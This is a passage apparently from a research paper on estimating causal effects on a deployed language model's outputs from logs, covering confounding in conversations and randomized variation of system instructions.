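Very little work has tried to estimate, from logs alone, what drives a deployed language model's outputs. The closest is *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses records of a query, the prompt that accompanied it and a score for the answer. It summarizes each prompt with a few numbers and applies double machine learning, with the query as the covariate, because some queries are harder than others whatever the prompt. This is close to Khademi and Honavar's approach. But the researchers built the data set for this purpose and could include a standard control prompt for comparison. Users of a deployed model choose their own wording, and those who write careful prompts probably also ask different questions.

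The benchmarks come closer to records-only access, since the matching methods use only recorded texts and outputs. But the benchmark texts have known concepts and come from a single narrow task, such as screening applicants. Logs from a general-purpose assistant mix requests for recipes with requests for code, so close matches would be much rarer.

Conversations add another difficulty because the model's first answer becomes part of the input for its second and also affects what the user writes next. Suppose users become rude after a bad answer, and a model that has given one bad answer is likely to give another. Rude messages will then precede bad answers even if the model ignores tone. Adjusting for the earlier conversation would remove this bias but leave little overlap, as with the fraud detector's card histories. An analyst could avoid the problem by studying only first messages, but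 would then learn nothing about how the model behaves later in a conversation.

The company that runs the model could make its logs far more informative by randomizing part of the input. Many companies add their own instructions to each user's message. If a company randomly varied the tone of those instructions and recorded which version each user got, the tone would be unrelated to the user's question, and the difference in average outputs between versions would estimate the tone's effect.
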